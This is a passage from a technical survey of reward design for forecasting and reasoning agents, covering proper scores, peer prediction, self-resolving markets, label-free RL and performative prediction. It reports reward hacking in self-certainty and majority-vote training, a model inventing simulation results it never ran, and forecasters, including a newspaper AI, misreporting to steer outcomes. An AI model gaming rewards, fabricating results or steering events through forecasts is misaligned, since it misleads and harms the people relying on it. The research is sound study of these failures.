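This cannot happen when there are finitely many worlds and the prior excludes none of them. Say that one policy gathers strictly more evidence than another if some procedure can turn its records into accurate imitations of the other's in every world, but no procedure can do the reverse. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the policy that gathers strictly more evidence always has higher total information gain. The same holds for Brier gain and for any reward built in this way from a continuous, strictly convex curve.

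The theorem covers only undiscounted totals. With a discount of 10% per step, an agent would rather learn one bit now than wait ten steps to learn both that bit and a second one, because the pair would then be worth only 0.70 times as much as the one bit now. The theorem also assumes exact updating and does not establish whether a learning algorithm would find the best policy. Sometimes there is no best policy, as when an agent can read either of two bits but not both. Neither choice gathers more evidence than the other, and maximizing the reward can only give a compromise.

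### Agents that cannot use what they find

Exact updating is a strong assumption for a language model. In the cups game, suppose two cups remain and the agent has probability $r$ of correctly seeing whether a lifted cup hid the object. If it lifts one cup and answers accordingly, it is right with probability $r$, compared with 1/2 for a guess. A lift adds 0.5 to its chance of being right when $r = 1$, but only 0.1 when $r = 0.6$. If each lift has a penalty of 0.15, the agent with $r = 0.6$ does better by guessing. An outcome reward then trains it to lift fewer cups, which gives it less practice at interpreting what it sees.

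*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when such errors accumulate. It measures progress by the log of the probability the model gives to the true answer, and compares the model's updates with those of an exact Bayesian. If the model's updating errors grow as its belief gets further from the truth, its expected progress stops beyond some point, and it keeps asking questions that don't help. The paper calls this a belief trap.

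The trap also distorts what the agent learns from earlier turns. When a game ends in failure, the learning algorithm penalises all its turns, including good questions asked early on. On two tasks, Zou and colleagues found that the estimated value of early turns in failed games drifted downwards. They therefore end a training game early once the agent has made no progress for several turns, which they detect from signs such as repeated questions. Across five tasks, this raised performance by up to 30 points and reduced the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) by up to 34%.

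In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, much the same team (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding only outcomes, and separately tracked how well it asked informative questions and how well it updated on the replies. In one task, MediQ, the model reads a short description of a patient, questions a simulated patient and picks an answer. In another, it asks a user to compare items and works out how much the user cares about various attributes. The reward rose during training, but the questions became no more informative and sometimes less so, while updating improved only slightly.

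To find out why, they kept the questions fixed and passed the replies to a better updater, either a hand-written rule or a stronger model. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with reward than when the model did its own updating. The model had already been asking good questions, but it handled the answers so poorly that the rewards used for learning didn't reflect the questions' value.

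A second test replaced every reply from the MediQ patient with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 10.75 points and the trained model's by only 5.5. The trained model also stuck to its first judgement more often, with a consistency score of 92.8 against 78.7 before training. Its accuracy had improved mainly because it guessed better from the opening description, and it depended less on the replies to its questions. Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking. They prove, under a long list of assumptions, that when both skills are weak, their weakness limits how fast outcome training can improve them, so a model is slow to leave this state.

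The method for breaking the lock keeps the outcome reward unchanged and labels individual turns. A question gets a plus if the reply contained something new and a minus if it didn't. An update gets a plus if the model's stated confidence in the true answer rose and a minus if it fell. Training then shifts credit from the minus turns to the plus turns of the same game, with the shifts adding up to zero. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B, out of 100.

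| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | Questions labelled | Questions and updates labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 15.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Diagnosis (MediQ) | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

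The labels helped in all 28 comparisons, including those with two further preference tasks and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 66.7 points. Labelling only the questions also improved the updating, as one would expect if each skill had been limiting the other.

Some of the gain does not come from the information in the labels. Zou and colleagues flipped labels at random on the three-attribute task. With half of them flipped, the labels carry no information, yet the model still scored 30.3, compared with 18.3 for outcome training. The score fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% of labels flipped, but was 65.0 with 20% flipped, so results on this task evidently vary a lot between runs. That variation might explain a gain of 5 or 10 points, but not one of 62.

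The labels for updates also ignore how far the confidence moved. A model that states 50% when the evidence supports 70% gets a plus equally often whether it moves to 70% or to 100%. Rewarding the size of the rise would not fix this, because over a whole game the rises and falls add up to the final probability of the true answer minus the initial one. That is the linear score again, which favours claiming certainty. Rewarding the change in the logarithm of that probability would avoid the problem, because the total would be the final log score minus the initial one.

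## Rewards when no outcome is checked

The labels that Zou and colleagues attach to each update require someone to know the true answer, but for many questions nobody ever will. Economists can't observe what would have happened without a policy, and nobody can check a forecast about the next century in time to reward the forecaster. A reward for answering such questions has to depend on what other agents report or on the agent's own beliefs.

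### Paying for agreement with a peer

In the earlier example, the disease has a prior of 0.1, and the test comes up positive for 90% of people who have it and 20% of those who don't. Two clinics each test the same patient once, their errors are independent, and nobody ever learns whether she is ill. A client wants each clinic to report its result truthfully.

The simplest scheme, output agreement, gives a reward of 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. A clinic with a positive result thinks the patient is ill with probability 1/3, so it expects the other test to be positive with probability 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.43. Reporting a negative result gives it a 57% chance of a match, so lying earns it a higher expected reward.

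Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, treats each clinic's report as a forecast of the other clinic's report. The client knows the prior and the error rates, so it can translate "positive" into a 43% chance that the other clinic reports "positive", and "negative" into a 21% chance. It then applies a proper score to that forecast, using the other clinic's report as the outcome. If the other clinic is honest, a clinic gets its best expected score by reporting honestly, because the honest report translates into its actual belief.

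Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works even if the client doesn't know the prior or the error rates. It asks many respondents for their own answer and for the share of respondents who will give each answer. Answer $k$ earns

$$\ln \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A log score for the predictions, paid separately, keeps those honest. An answer therefore earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Someone with a positive result expects more positives than someone with a negative result does, so she thinks the others will underestimate how common her answer is.

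Suppose a large number of clinics test the patient. If she is ill, 90% report a positive result and the mean prediction is 40%, so "positive" earns ln(0.90/0.40) = 0.80. If she is healthy, 20% report a positive result and the mean prediction is 24%, so "positive" earns −0.19. A clinic with a positive result thinks she is ill with probability 1/3 and healthy with probability 2/3, so it expects to earn 0.14 by reporting it. The first four rows of the table give the expected payment for a clinic's answer when all the others are honest. The payments for peer prediction use the Brier score.

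| Result and report | Output agreement | Peer prediction | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, reports positive | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| Positive, reports negative | 0.57 | −0.30 | −0.54 |
| Negative, reports negative | 0.79 | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Negative, reports positive | 0.21 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| All clinics ignore their results | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0 |

For output agreement and peer prediction, the last row covers the case where every clinic always reports a negative result. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no clinic gains by changing its own report alone. Under peer prediction, honest clinics average −0.19, so they all do better by ignoring their tests and always reporting a negative result. With the truth serum, clinics can toss a coin for their answer and predict an even split. Each answer then earns ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and a clinic gains nothing by reporting its test result instead.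 Honest clinics average more than this, at 0.08.

Designers usually deal with uninformative equilibria by asking many similar questions and using the statistical relationship between agents' reports to give lower rewards to answers that ignore the evidence. This method doesn't work when there is only one question.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market for a single yes-or-no question whose answer may never come out. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts, and replaces the current forecast with a new one. After each report the market closes with a small probability $\alpha$. The last trader's forecast $r$ then takes the place of the outcome, and a trader who changed the forecast from $q'$ to $q$ receives

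$$\sum_i r_i \ln \frac{q_i}{q'_i}$$

The sum $-\sum_i r_i \ln q_i$ is the cross-entropy between $r$ and $q$, so the trader is paid the amount by which they reduced it. The last $k$ traders receive a flat fee instead, because too little evidence arrived after their reports.

In the earlier market settled by the weather, Alice raised the forecast of rain from 50% to 70%, which earned her 0.34 if it rained and lost her 0.51 if it didn't. If the market is instead settled by the last trader's forecast, and that forecast is 90%, the same change earns Alice 0.9 × 0.34 − 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.25, whether or not it rains.

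Her best report is the forecast she expects the last trader to make, so the scheme works only if that equals her own belief. Suppose a clinic with a positive result believes the patient has a 33% chance of being ill, and a second clinic sets $r$ without seeing the first report. The second clinic will say 33% or 1%, depending on its own test. The first clinic expects an average of 15%, so it reports that, which moves its report from its true belief towards the prior of 10%. If the second clinic instead sees an honest report and updates on it, it will say 69% or 6%, and the average the first clinic expects is exactly 33%, as Bayes' rule guarantees.

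Showing the report to the last trader creates a different problem, because a lie can influence the forecast that determines the payment. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50%. The first trader's evidence can move her to either 49% or 99%, and the second trader's evidence barely matters. If the first trader believes 49% and reports it, the second trader also ends up near 49%, and the first trader's cross-entropy score is −0.693. If she falsely reports 99%, the second trader believes her and also reports about 99%, which raises her score to −0.055.

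The remedy is to have enough traders in between. If their evidence is independent given the true answer, it gradually drowns out the lie. Let $\beta$ be the sum, over the possible pieces of evidence $x$, of $\sqrt{P(x \mid \text{yes})\,P(x \mid \text{no})}$, which is 1 for worthless evidence and 0 for decisive evidence. Let $\eta$ be the smallest probability of any piece of evidence under either answer. The gap between a trader's own belief and the final forecast she expects is then at most

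$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)\beta^k$$

For the clinics' test, $\beta$ is 0.71 and $\eta$ is 0.1, so every two further tests halve the bound, and 16 tests bring it below one percentage point. Because each clinic could plausibly claim only two results, only ten later tests are needed to make honesty strictly best, according to the formula for that threshold. A designer who wants about 40 scored forecasts and 10 flat fees would close the market with probability 1/50 after each report.

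The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral, update by Bayes' rule, share a prior, and know all this about each other. Different evidence must lead to different beliefs, so that later traders can infer the evidence behind each forecast. The pieces of evidence must be independent given the answer, and none may be nearly worthless or nearly decisive. Honest reporting is then a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that a trader who believes the earlier forecasts were honest and expects the later ones to be can't gain by lying. Independence seems the hardest condition to meet. If all the clinics used the same faulty batch of tests, they would push the forecast in the same wrong direction, and the last clinic would confirm the mistake.

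Repeating one agreed number is also an equilibrium, but an unattractive one, because a trader who leaves the forecast unchanged receives ln 1 = 0 and only the first trader can earn anything. An honest first clinic expects 0.10, the information gain from its test, but prefers to repeat the number if the test costs more than that. Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly effort and tests of the market on people to later work. They also warn against scoring each trader against the trader a fixed even number of steps later, because traders could then alternate between 0% and 100% and collect unlimited payments.

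### Agreeing with oneself

A single language model has no peers with separate evidence, but a trainer can compare its answers with its own beliefs. Suppose an agent with beliefs $b$ draws a hypothesis from those beliefs, names it, and receives the log of the probability it gave to that hypothesis. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_i b_i \ln b_i = -H(b)$$

where $H$ is the entropy in natural units. The expected log score under an exact posterior $p$ would be $\sum_i p_i \ln b_i$. Replacing $p$ with $b$ removes the only part of the formula that depended on the evidence.

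In the cups game, after cups 1 and 3 turn out to be empty, an agent that splits its belief evenly between cups 2 and 4 earns −0.69. An agent that is certain of cup 4 earns 0, and so does an agent that is certain of cup 1, even though it has just seen that cup 1 is empty.

Antunes and colleagues described a case in which the learning algorithm turned an improper reward into a proper one, but that doesn't happen here. REINFORCE's average step is $\sum_i \ln b_i\,\nabla b_i$, which is the gradient of $-H(b)$ because the probabilities always sum to 1. With two hypotheses, training therefore raises whichever probability is already above one half.

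Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can still improve accuracy for a while. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven questions out of ten, and 20% of the time on the other three, where it usually gives one particular wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now gives a wrong answer with probability 1 on the other three questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

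### Training on confidence and majority votes

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a model's confidence as its only reward. Their measure, self-certainty, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's probabilities for the next token, averaged over the response. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO and compared this reward with two others. The table gives accuracy in percent.

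| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matches the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matches the model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training a model to increase its self-certainty worked nearly as well on mathematics as training it with correct answers, and better on code, which the model never saw in training. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that models tend to be less confident when they lack the relevant knowledge. A model can raise its confidence by reasoning in more detail, and the trained model did write longer responses. Its confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence of a model trained with correct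 answers did.

The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and self-certainty training raised its score to 71.1%. Much of that gain must come from learning to write a coherent response. The 3B model's gains on mathematics came very early. After ten updates it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on the harder problems, slightly above its final scores.

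Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the most common of its 32 answers to each question. On three competition tests, accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, the peak matched that of training on correct answers. The third, DAPO, is a harder set of 17,398 problems. With it, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training on correct answers finally reached, and then collapsed.

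The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If all 32 responses to a question agree, they all earn the full reward, so giving one answer to every question is an optimal policy. A later paper, *Co-rewarding* (2025), found a milder collapse. The model kept its reasoning mostly intact but consistently put a wrong answer in the final box, and its performance on other tasks hardly changed. Rewards for confidence or low entropy did wider damage, because the model concentrated its probability on a very small set of tokens.

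Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. The first was to check accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO and stop training in time, which worked because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. They could choose these problems by how often the model's answers agreed, which requires no labels. The third was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. This was stable and worked about as well as updating the answers during training, so most of the benefit seems to come from information already in the original model.

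Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that training failed when a fixed model scored confidence but stayed stable when the current model did. With the original model as the fixed scorer, the trained model learned by about step 100 to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its average confidence score, and accuracy collapsed. The results probably differ because a fixed majority answer is specific to its question, so a stock answer no longer earns a reward, while a fixed confidence scorer rewards any text that is predictable to it.

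Updating the scorer doesn't seem to be enough to prevent failure in longer runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards for self-certainty and for majority answers on several models, and all but one failed under prolonged training with either reward. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, stayed stable on mathematics with the majority-answer reward but collapsed after about 200 steps with the self-certainty reward.

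Defenders of this kind of training rely on the majority being right more often than a single response. Shafayat and colleagues expect the training to help as long as this is true, and the success with easy problems fits that condition. But training changes the model, so a condition that held at the start can stop holding. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works, and notes that gains can also come from spurious rewards or from test material in the training data. Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards, which led to collapse, so spurious rewards don't easily explain their results.

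### How well language models update

A model's own beliefs would be a better standard if it updated them correctly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models do this, using invented proteins. The model receives a prior over eight classes of protein, the exact probability distributions for each class, and the results of up to six experiments. It then states a posterior, which the researchers compare with the correct one.

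All five open models tested did badly when they had to answer without reasoning first. Each model chose its own experiments, and its final probability for the true class was over 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian that also chose its own. In a small example with four classes and one measurement, the correct posterior was 96.7% for one class and 3.3% for another. Gemma-4-31B-it gave them 64.3% and 35.7%, which is the right order, but with odds of under 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. When it could reason first, it gave the exact figures. Across the full test, the reasoning models' errors were close to zero and came mostly from arithmetic mistakes or running out of space.

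Reasoning was not enough when the posterior had no exact formula. The next table shows Gemini-2.5-Pro's beliefs after two experiments on four classes. The reference posterior comes from a simulation. For each set of beliefs, the last two rows give the reward for agreeing with oneself and the expected log score under the reference posterior.

| | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
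|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Self-agreement reward | −1.34 | −0.55 | −0.69 | −1.33 |
| Expected log score | −1.34 | −2.42 | minus infinity | −1.34 |

When the model could only reason, it correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, described running one it could not run, and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it permanently ruled out two classes that together had a 42% chance of being right. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation. The self-agreement reward is highest for the invented results and lowest for the nearly correct beliefs.

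The prompts in these tests included the prior and the likelihoods. Most open questions don't include them, and a model's probabilities can then depend on how it is asked. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events in separate chats. In most cases the answers broke a basic rule of probability. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 in 2026 and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. The counts of violations don't show how large the errors are, because they include every violation, however small, and the models' answers vary somewhat at random.

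Asking the related questions in a single chat reduced the violations to 10% of 30 scenarios for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario for Gemma-4-31B-it. Having its earlier answers in context evidently helps a model stay consistent with them, but this doesn't prevent errors if the first answer was wrong.

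## A forecaster who affects or cares about the outcome

The proofs that honesty earns the best expected score assume that announcing a forecast does not change the event. But a forecast of a bank run can start one, and a forecast of a flood can persuade a city to build a barrier. The forecaster may also own shares in the company that would build the barrier. Even under a strictly proper score, a forecaster in these cases can be better off saying something she does not believe.

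### Forecasts that change the odds

Let $f(p)$ be the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced $p$. She knows this function and the client doesn't. Her announcement is honest if $p = f(p)$, because she then still believes it after making it. Such a forecast is called self-confirming, or a fixed point of $f$. (If nobody reacts to forecasts, $f$ is constant, and the only self-confirming forecast is the ordinary honest one.)

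In terms of the convex curve $G$ behind every proper score, her expected score is $G(p) + G'(p)(f(p)-p)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the best report strictly between 0 and 1:

$$G''(p)\,(f(p)-p) + G'(p)\,f'(p) = 0$$

$G'(p)$ is the difference between her score if the event happens and her score if it doesn't, so it measures her stake in the event. At a self-confirming forecast the first term is zero, so the second must be zero too, which means that either a small change in her report has no effect on the event or she has no stake in it. Under the Brier score her stake is $2p-1$, which is zero only at 50%.

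Suppose $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. The only self-confirming forecast is 60%.

| Announced | True probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.300 | minus infinity |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.218 | −0.638 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.200 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier score, her best report is 100%, even though the event then has a 20% chance of not happening. The inaccuracy lowers her expected score, but reporting 100% also makes the event more predictable, which raises her score by more. Under the log score, her best report is about 82%.

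Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper score has this problem. Take any forecast $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose first that $f(p) = p$, so that every forecast confirms itself and earns $G(p)$. Since $G$ is strictly convex, some other forecast earns more than $p^*$. Now change $f$ so that it pulls every probability a little towards $p^*$. Only $p^*$ is still self-confirming, but the scores barely change, so the other forecast still earns more. Moreover, if $f$ is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that a self-confirming forecast between 0 and 1 is the best report is zero.

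Making $G$ flat would remove the stake, because an honest forecaster would expect the same score whatever the probability, but it would also remove the penalty for misreporting, which comes from the curvature of $G$. A client could instead deduct 0.2 from the Brier score whenever the event happens, which cancels the stake at 60% and keeps the score strictly proper. But she would already have to know the self-confirming forecast to choose that deduction.

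### How far the best report is from the truth

Rearranging the condition gives the size of the error:

$$p - f(p) = \frac{G'(p)\,f'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, the error is at most $L/2$ under the Brier score and about $0.22L$ under the log score. These limits also hold when the best report is 0 or 1. For a yes-or-no event and a straight-line $f$, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach the limits for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes, the best report under the Brier score is always 0 or 1, and the error shrinks as the slope increases because the outcome becomes more likely to match the report.

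They also simulated 948 random linear worlds with five outcomes under the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is equivalent to shifting about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was above 0.138. The distance depended more on where the self-confirming forecast lay than on how strongly the forecast influenced the outcome.

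For yes-or-no events, a client can make the error as small as she likes by using a score with $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$. The ratio $G'/G''$ is then $1/K$ everywhere, so the error is at most $L/K$. To keep it within one percentage point when $L = 0.5$, she needs $K = 50$. A small misreport near 75% then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 72 billion ($e^{25}$) times as much as the same misreport near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, so the guarantee is of little practical use. No score can provide it for three or more outcomes.

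Some worlds have several self-confirming forecasts. In their bank-run example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the run happens with the published probability. Under the Brier score, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of −0.09. The AI does better by announcing that a run is certain, because the run then happens with probability 94.6% and the AI's expected score is −0.054. Publishing 10% would have left the bank fairly safe, but publishing the AI's preferred forecast makes its collapse almost certain.

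A different training procedure avoids the incentive. It keeps the current probabilities fixed while the forecaster adjusts her report to match them, then updates the probabilities in response to the new report, and repeats. With $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$, a forecaster who starts at 100% moves to 80%, 70%, 65% and so on towards 60%. In the bank example, the procedure ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above, so the final report is honest but the bank's likely fate depends on the starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up near self-confirming forecasts if each trader has only a small weight, because no single trader can then gain much by influencing the event.

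Much ordinary training resembles this procedure, because it fits a model to past outcomes that the model couldn't have influenced. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways steering could still appear. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, developers might keep the models that score best after deployment, or a habit learned on historical data might turn into steering once the model's forecasts affect events. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes can produce steering more directly, because it strengthens whatever reports preceded high scores, including reports that made the event easier to predict.

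### Forecasts that guide a choice

A forecast often affects the outcome only because someone acts on it. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. A certain type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast matches the risk it leads to, because any forecast up to 70% leads to a risk of 90% and any higher forecast leads to a risk of 20%. Under the Brier score, the best report is exactly 70%, with an expected score of −0.13, while any higher report scores no better than −0.41. The forecaster therefore reports 70%, and these patients don't get the extra care they need.

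The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the lower reported risk. The forecaster's reports can't change the risk under either treatment, but they can still influence which treatment the hospital chooses. If she truthfully reports 20% with extra care and 90% without it, the patient gets the extra care and her expected score is −0.16. If she instead reports 95% with extra care, the patient goes without it and her expected score is −0.09. Nobody will find out that the 95% was false, because the patient never gets the extra care.

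Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, work out which scores remain proper for each way of turning forecasts into decisions. If the hospital gives every treatment some chance of being used, a strictly proper score exists. For instance, the hospital could follow the better forecast for 99% of patients and do the opposite for the other 1%, then divide each patient's Brier score by the probability of the treatment they got. The forecaster's expected total is then the sum of her two ordinary Brier scores, so she gains nothing by steering. But one patient in a hundred goes without care, which adds 0.7 deaths per hundred patients. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to such choices, and that a model would need an enormous amount of data to learn from actions that are almost never taken.

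If the hospital always chooses the treatment with the better forecast, no score is strictly proper, because lies about the untried treatment can go unpunished. Chen and Kash therefore use a weaker standard, which requires that the forecaster have a strict incentive to be honest about any action that might be taken and no incentive to lie about the others. Othman and Sandholm proposed a score in 2010 that meets this standard. If $r$ is the reported chance of survival under the chosen treatment, the forecaster receives $2r - r^2$ if the patient survives and $-r^2$ if not. An honest forecaster's expected reward is 0.64 if the hospital gives extra care and 0.01 if it doesn't, so she wants the patient to get the care.

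This is the same formula as the RLCR reward, a Brier score plus 1 for success. Without that bonus, the forecaster would steer the hospital to whichever treatment has the more predictable result.

The bonus requires the client to say what counts as success. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how an expert can be paid when the client follows his recommendation and values some outcomes more than others. They find that every proper payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Under the formula above, an expert who reports $r$ buys $2r$ shares for a total price of $r^2$, and each share pays 1 if the patient survives. The price of a share rises as he buys, so he buys until it reaches what he thinks a share is worth, which reveals his estimate. Owning shares also makes him want the action to succeed.

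The client can strictly elicit only one thing about the recommended action, its expected value. If she also paid for the accuracy of the full forecast, her payments would favour predictable actions. Suppose the best plan leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and a bad plan leads to one outcome for certain. With the Brier score summed over the outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.75 for the best plan and 0 for the bad one, so the expert would recommend the bad plan.

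Markets for such forecasts can also reward traders for misreporting their beliefs. In another example from Othman and Sandholm, traders are paid for improving the forecast of whichever action is taken. One trader believes that two actions have success rates of 80% and 75%, while the market has them at 80% and 30%. Correcting the 30% to 75% earns her nothing, because the first action will still be taken. If she raises it to 81% instead, the second action is taken, and she expects to earn $0.45^2 - 0.06^2$, or about 0.20, because 81% is closer than 30% to the 75% she believes. Later traders with the same beliefs gain nothing by lowering the 81% to 75%. Chen and Kash also show that randomising the decision does not always help. Under one rule that picks actions in proportion to their reported success rates, a trader who believes both forecasts are correct does best to replace each with their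 average.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson removes the incentive to steer without asking the client what she values. At least two forecasters report on every action. Once the client has acted, each forecaster receives her own score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(r_i, x) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(r_j, x)$$

Here $s$ is a strictly proper score and $r_i$ is forecaster $i$'s forecast for the chosen action. The rewards always add up to zero. Choosing an action that is easier to predict raises everyone's score but leaves the differences between scores the same. With two forecasters, either can guarantee zero by copying the other, so neither can expect more than zero in equilibrium.

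The client judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both of the hospital's forecasters claim that the risk with extra care is 95%. If one of them instead reports the true risk of 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the honest forecaster gains $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$ at the other's expense. Now suppose both claim that the risk without extra care is only 10%. If one of them instead reports the true risk of 90%, the hospital still acts on the other's forecast and withholds care, but the honest forecaster gains $0.8^2 = 0.64$. So neither joint lie is an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes her preferred action and all forecasters are honest about it. He also shows that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this.

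A client may be reluctant to ignore the less favourable forecasts. With two forecasters, she can average their forecasts and the result still holds. With more than two, one honest forecaster may be unable to shift the average enough to change the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, solves this by leaving each forecaster out of the average with a small probability.

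The experiments used a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a random neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated client tended to choose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. The training deliberately let models learn from the effect of their forecasts on the client's choice. Models trained on an ordinary log score became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell, and the client's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the client did better. Zero-sum training also stopped models that had already learned to steer the client's choice from doing so. It worked faster than just removing the incentive to steer, provided that the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model.

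The theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities and play an equilibrium. If the first assumption fails, a forecaster who knows more than her rivals about one action can profit from steering the client towards it. Suppose two forecasters both know that extra care has a 20% risk of death. A new drug has a 40% risk, which the first forecaster knows, but the second believes it is 70%. If the hospital gives extra care, both earn zero. If the first forecaster claims that the drug's risk is 19%, the hospital uses the drug, and she expects to gain $0.30^2 - 0.21^2$, or about 0.05, because her claim is still closer to the true risk than her rival's. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work, and notes that in the experiments competing versions of one model disagreed without becoming dishonest.

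### A forecaster with an outside stake

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) studies forecasters who gain or lose from the decision their forecasts inform, as well as from their score. In its example, a city asks experts how likely an extreme storm is, then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company wants the city to spend more, and one whose property would lose value wants it to spend less.

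Say the city spends \$100 million times the reported probability, and the expert privately receives 0.1% of the spending. The city pays her \$1 million times 1 minus the squared error of her forecast. If she overstates the probability by $\epsilon$, she gains \$100,000 × $\epsilon$ from the construction and loses \$1 million × $\epsilon^2$ from the payment. She does best with $\epsilon = 0.05$, and the city overspends by \$5 million. In general, if spending rises by $\ell$ per unit of reported probability, the expert's stake per dollar spent is $c$ and the city's budget for payments is $\beta$, then

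$$\epsilon = \frac{c\,\ell}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{overspending} = \frac{c\,\ell^2}{2\beta}$$

Increasing the budget tenfold makes the lie ten times smaller, but no budget removes it. Close to the truth, the penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain grows in proportion to its size, so a small enough lie always benefits the forecaster. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. For any decision that depends on the forecasts, and any payment scheme with a limited budget, some beliefs lead to a wrong decision. The size of the mistake is at least proportional to the ratio of outside stakes to budget.

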